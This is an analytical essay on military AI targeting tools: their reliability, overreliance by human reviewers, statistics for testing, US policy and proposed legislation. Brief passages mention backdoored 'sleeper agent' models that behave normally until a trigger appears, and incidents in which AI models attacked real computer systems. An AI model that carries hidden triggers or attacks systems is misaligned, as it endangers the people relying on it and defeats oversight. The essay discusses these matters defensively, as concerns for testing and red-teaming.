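Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now puts more effort into work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult, and the team does not yet consider its tools for translating internal activity into text reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

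Such tools can still help investigators after a mistake. Anthropic has used them to study incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems, often to find out what had driven the model's decision. The same methods might reveal that a model had represented a building as a school and recommended striking it anyway. They would not have helped with the database entry for Minab, because even a perfect trace would have shown only that the software correctly used a wrong label.

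### When explanations help people find errors

A check is worth making when $e\,d\,L > c$, which suggests that an explanation can help by raising $d$, the chance that a check reveals an error, or by lowering $c$, the burden of checking. It can do harm by making users underestimate $e$, the chance of an error.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) supports this account with five studies in which 731 people tried to solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. Mazes suit this kind of help unusually well because anyone can follow a highlighted path and see whether it runs into a wall. A link to a recent satellite picture of a target would be similarly easy to check, but a paragraph on why a man is probably a militant would be harder.

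Letting users check an AI's steps doesn't guarantee a good result. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) studied workflows that let users inspect intermediate steps and supporting documents while judging factual claims with an AI's help. The 233 participants averaged 66% accuracy across all versions of the task, while the AI alone was right 70% of the time. Participants didn't follow the AI blindly, but on average their changes to its answers slightly lowered accuracy.

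Romeo and Conti (2025) found a broader version of this problem in *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration*, a review of 35 studies. Explanations often made users more accepting of a system without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that were either too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people.

Acceptance and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. In a study for the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) found that experienced professionals worked more accurately with an AI whose recommendations were more explainable, even though they engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. People who did not consider themselves experts were more likely to accept recommendations simply because the AI presented them differently each time. An army that judged explanations by how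 often its staff accepted the recommendations might therefore reject a display that made its experts more accurate and buy one that only varied its presentation.

Understanding a model also doesn't always lead people to accept its advice. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion* describes an experiment that Kate Kellogg helped run at Tapestry, a fashion company. Employees deciding how much stock to send to shops did not always trust a model more when they could see how it worked. Someone who understands how a model works can also think of reasons, good or bad, to overrule it.

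### Dividing cases by confidence

An organisation can let software decide some cases and people decide the rest, instead of improving how they work together on the same case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a way to choose which cases go to each and tested it on fact-checking (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025, updated August 2026).

Their method requires an AI that gives a calibrated probability, $x$, that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it picks the more likely answer and is right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. The researchers measure $V(x)$, the probability that a person who sees $x$ classifies the statement correctly. The AI should decide when $\max(x, 1-x)$ is larger than $V(x)$. These invented figures show how the rule works.

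| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person shown the probability is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | 90% | AI |
| 60% | 60% | 74% | Person |
| 5% | 95% | 88% | AI |

In the experiment, online participants earned rewards for correctly classifying statements, and GPT-4o supplied the probabilities. When the AI was confident, people would have done better to follow it. They trusted the AI about the right amount but trusted their own judgement too much, so they gave the AI's probability too little weight. This overconfidence is a different problem from the aversion reported in Israel, and source data about the AI's reasoning might do little to correct it.

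The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's probability. Hiding the probability in those uncertain cases made almost no difference, so nearly all the benefit came from how the cases were divided between the AI and people. A second round of the experiment tested five policies, and their accuracy came within 1.6 percentage points of the method's predictions.

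When a person has to make every decision, as most militaries say they require for strikes, showing the probability every time worked best. A simpler three-level display, like a traffic light, worked about as well, and giving people no AI help was significantly worse.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that people made less effort when the AI was confident, although this had little effect on accuracy. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found a much more damaging effect among 181 professional recruiters who each reviewed 44 résumés. Recruiters with a better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with a worse one. Dividing the cases partly avoids this problem, because nobody has to stay alert through a long run of recommendations that are nearly always right.

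People have less to add as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would send people far fewer statements, though still a substantial share. That policy would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

The method is riskier in targeting than in fact-checking because it needs calibrated probabilities, and a detector calibrated in one place can be badly overconfident in another. Suppose software decides 800 of 1,000 cases without human review because it is 97% confident in each. If that confidence is justified, it makes 24 errors. If snow or camouflage has cut its real accuracy to 80%, it makes 160.

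Measuring $V(x)$ also requires knowing the right answers, which armies rarely get for strikes on people. The experiment treated calling a true statement false as no worse than calling a false one true. The method can accommodate other goals, and for strikes it would have to, because killing the wrong people is usually much worse than postponing a strike.

One way to reflect that difference would be to let software suspend a strike on its own but require a person to approve every strike. The software could, for example, suspend a strike when it classifies the building as a school with high confidence. Analysts could then spend most of their time on the targets classified with the least confidence. An enemy might exploit the rule by making depots look like schools, so a person would also have to be able to lift a suspension.

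Even under this arrangement, some of the worst errors would get too little review. Software that relied on the official database would have had no basis for giving the building in Minab a low confidence score, so analysts who concentrated on low-confidence targets would have looked at it last.

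## American rules for testing and fielding decision-support software

American rules set no maximum error rate for decision-support tools, even though how much an armed force lets software decide should depend on how often the software is wrong. The Pentagon's most detailed testing rules for AI-enabled systems apply to weapons and mostly do not cover software like Maven.

### How far Directive 3000.09 reaches

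The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (current version 2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Developers must test both kinds under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The armed services must also train operators and certify that they have done so.

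The directive applies only to weapon systems. It counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if its software finds possible targets, points them out to an operator or ranks them, so it covers that kind of advice only if the software is part of a weapon.

| Software | Directive's testing rules apply | Senior officials must approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself | Yes | Usually |
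| Supervised automatic defence of a base or ship against missiles | Yes | No |
| Software in a weapon that suggests targets to its operator | Yes | No |
| Separate software that recommends targets or plans | No | No |

When approval is required, three senior officials must grant it before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required the review.

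Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the directive does not cover software that generates target recommendations. That is the natural reading for Maven as a separate product, but it is less clear whether the directive applies where Maven sends fire orders directly to artillery units. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them.

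Adding decision-support software to the list would not be enough, because the directive is mainly meant to prevent "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. At Minab, commanders apparently meant to strike the building but were wrong about what it was. Rules for advisory software also have to cover the information used to select targets, because a strike can hit its intended target and still kill the wrong people.

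The directive sets no numerical error rate, even for weapons. It calls for "sufficient confidence" that a system works as expected and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set. Omitting a number is reasonable in a general policy. False alarms are more tolerable in a ship's last-ditch missile defence than in a weapon used in a city, so someone has to set a threshold for each use.

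Other rules do apply to advisory tools. The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, call for well-defined uses and for testing throughout a system's life. Army doctrine makes commanders the final authority on targets and acceptable risk, as Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* points out. Neither sets a limit on how many wrong recommendations are acceptable. The directive also doesn't bind the CIA, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, although the CIA misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

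### Faster adoption and a smaller testing office

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 holds that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using imperfect AI. It set a goal of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their public release and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The AI principles and Directive 3000.09 are department policy, so the Pentagon can change them without congressional approval.

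In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. This could improve testing, because such programmes normally have formal requirements and test plans. The decision also makes Maven harder to abandon. The Pentagon has not published a minimum accuracy for Maven.

The office best placed to check such claims has shrunk. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports on whether major systems work in realistic conditions, independently of the people who buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from more than 90 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support, saying this would remove duplicated work. Some of that work may have been redundant, but the office was cut while the number of AI systems to test was growing. In a summary for its personnel, the Royal Australian Air Force reports experts' warnings that the Pentagon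 lacks the staff, facilities and procedures to verify rapidly changing AI independently.

If the government can't test the software itself, it has to rely more on the sellers. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, notes that technology companies already have a growing role in testing and overseeing products in which they have a financial stake. Even a vendor that tests honestly may choose conditions that suit its product.

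Congress has started to address the gap. The defence authorisation act for 2026 created a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. For 2027, the House armed services committee proposed extending Directive 3000.09 to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said this would be a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's article *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Congress had not enacted the proposal by early December 2026.

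### What international texts ask for

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding, but it is broader than the directive because it applies to military AI in general, including decision support. States that endorse it say they should train the people who use such systems, or approve their use, to understand the systems' capabilities and limits well enough to judge each situation and reduce the risk of automation bias.

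The draft text in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons also refers to automation bias (Kahn 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*). Those talks concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so even a binding agreement might not cover a tool that only recommends targets. The Political Declaration does cover such tools, but it does not specify how much training is enough or how a state should check that it worked, so a state could meet the commitment with an hour of training.

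### What 299 successful trials show

Suppose testers want evidence that a tool is wrong less than 1% of the time. They give it $n$ cases with known answers, and it gets every one right. If its true error rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of a perfect score is $(1-p)^n$. Testers can claim 95% confidence if a tool with an error rate of 1% would have had at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

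$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

They therefore need 299 trials without a failure. Stricter limits take many more.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 95% means that the test would pass a tool with an error rate of 1% or more at most one time in 20. The chance that a tool that passes is good enough is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how good such tools usually are.

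The test also often rejects good tools. A tool that is wrong only 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, would still have a 78% chance of making at least one error in 299 trials. Testers can allow for this by planning a longer test, since 473 trials with at most one error, or 628 with at most two, would support the same claim. They have to choose the plan beforehand, because adding trials after each failure until the results look acceptable would let bad tools pass too often.

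The formula assumes independent trials, which are hard to obtain. Three hundred frames from one video of a truck provide little more evidence than one trial. If testers use ten pictures from each of 30 sites, and the detector always gets either all or none of a site's pictures right, they have only 30 independent trials, enough to rule out an error rate of about 10% but not 1%.

Testers must also decide which kind of error to count. Where only one vehicle in 100 is military, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles would still flag about as many civilian vehicles as military ones. For software that proposes plans, testers first have to agree on what counts as an error.

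Even a well-designed test can show how reliable a system is only in conditions like those tested. Suppose a detector is wrong 1% of the time in clear weather and 70% of the time in snow, and a fifth of the images in actual use show snow. Its overall error rate is about 15%, however many clear-weather trials it passed. Testing every combination of four landscapes, three kinds of weather, and day or night would take 24 sets of 299 trials, or 7,176 trials. Armies can reduce that number by testing the most dangerous combinations first and forbidding use in the others.

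### Updates and opponents who adapt

Test results for one version of a tool are only indirect evidence about the next. An update that improves performance in snow can make it worse in deserts. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to check that changes to a weapon's software have not degraded critical safety features, and the same check would suit advisory tools. Testers can easily rerun old cases, but developers may tune the software to them, so each test also needs some new ones. Repeating the full test with all new cases after every monthly update would take 3,588 cases a year.

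Replacing the language model inside a tool is a larger change. In March 2026, Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reported that the Pentagon was phasing out Anthropic's Claude over six months. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in June the Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn court declaration that a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to Maven's workflows during the war with Iran. Tests of Maven with one of these models would not show how reliable it is with the other. Operators who had learned where the old model tended to fail would also have to learn where the new one does.

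An adaptive enemy undermines the statistics more seriously, because the formula assumes that the cases in use resemble those in the test. Suppose a detector fails on one camouflage pattern in 1,000. A test on 299 randomly chosen patterns would miss that weakness about 74% of the time. An enemy who discovers the weakness can paint every vehicle in that pattern, which raises the detector's error rate on them from 0.1% to 100%.

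Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn of "sleeper agents", models tampered with so that they behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Random tests will almost never contain the trigger. To find such weaknesses, testers need people who try to defeat the software, as well as information about who trained the model and on what data. Both can reveal failures that thousands of ordinary trials would miss, though neither produces a neat confidence level.

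Decision-support software has to be tested before fielding and monitored during use. Monitoring requires someone to find out what a sample of the targets really were, which armies often fail to do.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

Delaying a tool can also do harm. If it finds enemy missile launchers faster than people can, soldiers and civilians may die while testers finish their work. Retired General Joseph Votel, who once led US Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to help select targets because it goes through large amounts of data much faster than people do. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for closer attention to autonomous targeting, accepts that the case for military AI is serious and that no human team can match its speed.

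Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces used advanced AI against Iran but said that humans make the final decisions on targets, according to The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* (2026). David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, thinks the critical distinction is whether AI supports the process of finding and striking targets or controls it.

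The argument about delay is strongest when a tool is clearly better than what a unit already has. But nobody knows whether it is better without a test, and if it puts more civilians on target lists, fielding it sooner gets people killed sooner. Units can avoid part of this trade-off by running new software alongside the existing process without acting on its output. This would give them realistic evidence during the war, but they would not have the tool's benefits while they waited.

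Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that targeting software needs congressional oversight, but that the difficulty will be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the software improves. A rule requiring software to pass a specified test would make that easier than a fixed ban would, because developers would know what they had to demonstrate.

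### The September hearing

Oliverio reports that on 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The hearing appears to have been *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body. Its witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and the University of Massachusetts Boston. One of them, Steven Feldstein, has argued that military leaders confuse speed and scale with victory.

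Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, has made the same objection to human approval as a safeguard. She doubts that people who double-check a language model's work can catch every mistake. No check catches everything, so this alone is not a reason to reject the software, but the objection is stronger when the reviewer has no independent information, or only seconds to look, as B. described for Lavender's junior targets.

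Kahn agrees that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, but she would rely on testing, doctrine and rigorous training, which armed forces can impose on their staff more easily than companies can on their customers. A pilot, for example, can be responsible for an aircraft without controlling its every movement. When a US Navy F/A-18 launches from a carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick because the flight computer does better alone.

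Kahn's example works because catapult launches are alike, the Navy has done vast numbers of them, and failures are immediately obvious. Choosing targets in a new war has none of these advantages, so her approach suits ammunition forecasts and missile defence better than lists of suspected militants.

Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Western forces can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise, since a lawful strike might still alienate an ally or a community that supplies intelligence. Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which of these judgements must stay with people. Error rates could help determine whether software identifies a tank well enough, but they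 have little bearing on whether killing a particular commander is worth the political damage.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American firm, and Anthropic sued. The Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

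Anthropic's argument on weapons mainly concerned reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might eventually prove important for defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. The Pentagon held that law and its own policies already governed such uses, and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations.

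Both Anthropic and the Pentagon had a point. A developer knows things about its model's failures that a buyer may not, and Americans for Responsible Innovation stresses that nobody can reliably predict how trained systems behave outside their training conditions. But elected governments have good reason not to let each vendor write its own rules of war. Public test standards would reduce the conflict, because the Pentagon could show that a weapon had met them and Anthropic could say which test result would change its mind.

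Anthropic objected to removing people from decisions, not to helping people make them, and Claude's advisory work in Maven was not in dispute. The Pentagon nevertheless began phasing Claude out after it labelled the company a risk. Anthropic's distinction assumes the person adds reliability. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and a hurried officer rejects ten of the wrong ones and approves everything else. About 9% of the approved recommendations are still wrong, compared with 10% if the tool had acted alone. If a model is too unreliable to choose targets by itself, it is also too unreliable to advise someone who checks this little.

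### Proposals for accountability, buying and training

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, propose extending Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. They want the military to name one person accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force, and to have operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage.

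Accountability gives people a reason to check, and the students in Skitka's experiment who felt less responsible made more errors. But an accountable officer still needs evidence that could reveal the mistake. The review requirement would also take a lot of staff time. Four 15-minute reviews for each of 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 people. Those reviews would add little if all four reviewers consulted the same database, and one review with fresh imagery might be more useful.

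IAPS also proposes Pentagon-wide standards for buying such software. Vendors would have to show that it resists manipulation and follows its operators' intent, and might have to supply readable reasoning that accurately shows how it reached its answer. The last condition could be hard to meet, since recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A requirement to log the inputs, the model version, the recommendation and the human decision would be easier to enforce, and investigators could use the logs to calculate error rates. The other proposals are more research on reliability, with trials in realistic simulated "military ranges", and training for commanders and technical staff as well as operators.

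Several senators introduced bills with similar aims in May and June 2026. Just Security's review of them finds broad agreement on human judgement, testing and monitoring but little detail on what a successful test must show. Two of the proposals are more specific:

- Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would allow the Pentagon to waive its ban on certain autonomous weapons only if, among other conditions, their error rate did not exceed that of trained human operators.
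- Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence and assessments of how people and machines work together.

Slotkin's comparison gives testers a numerical standard, but they would have to measure human performance too, which Maven's team did not do for years. The standard could also be low. Human analysts in the 2024 comparison were right 84% of the time, so a system could match them while misidentifying 16% of objects. For advisory software, it would be more useful to compare people using the tool with the same people working without it, under the same time pressure, and Schiff's provision comes closer to that.

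None of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of how AI might harm civilians before a system is used, or a review of AI's role after a strike harms them. The bills also set no limit on the pace of targeting, so an army could meet most of the requirements and still approve targets faster than anyone could check them.

### Whether training can prevent group deference

Training can make people less likely to follow wrong advice. Skitka's warning about commission and omission errors reduced only commission errors. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, although nobody has shown that their training was the reason. Training can also have the opposite effect. Patriot crews reacted quickly and trusted the system, as the Army had taught them to.

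People in groups also defer to one another, not just to software. Suppose each of three officers, working alone, would reject a wrong recommendation 60% of the time. If they write down their views separately and one objection is enough to pause a strike, they stop about 94% of wrong recommendations. If the senior officer speaks first and the others agree, they stop only 60%. Collecting separate views takes longer and also pauses more sound recommendations. If each officer would object to 10% of those, the group would pause about 27% of them, compared with 10% when the others follow the senior officer.

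A junior officer who has taken a course on automation bias may still stay silent when a general wants a decision. Procedures can help by having people record their judgement before they see the software's answer or hear their commander's. A headquarters can also assign someone to argue against a recommendation, but this can fail too. Israeli military intelligence created a devil's advocate unit after the surprise attack of 1973, and it still had one when Hamas surprised it in October 2023. Dissent helps only if the dissenter has access to the evidence and commanders are willing to change their plans.

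The Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill would require training in how to question, override or disengage AI. To find out whether such training works, the Pentagon could randomly assign some staffs to receive it, then plant errors in exercises for all of them. If untrained staffs approved 20% of the errors and trained ones 10%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 200 independent decisions in each group. The Pentagon would need to score decisions by whole staffs, with the usual ranks and deadlines, and repeat the test months later, after some of the trained people had moved to other jobs.
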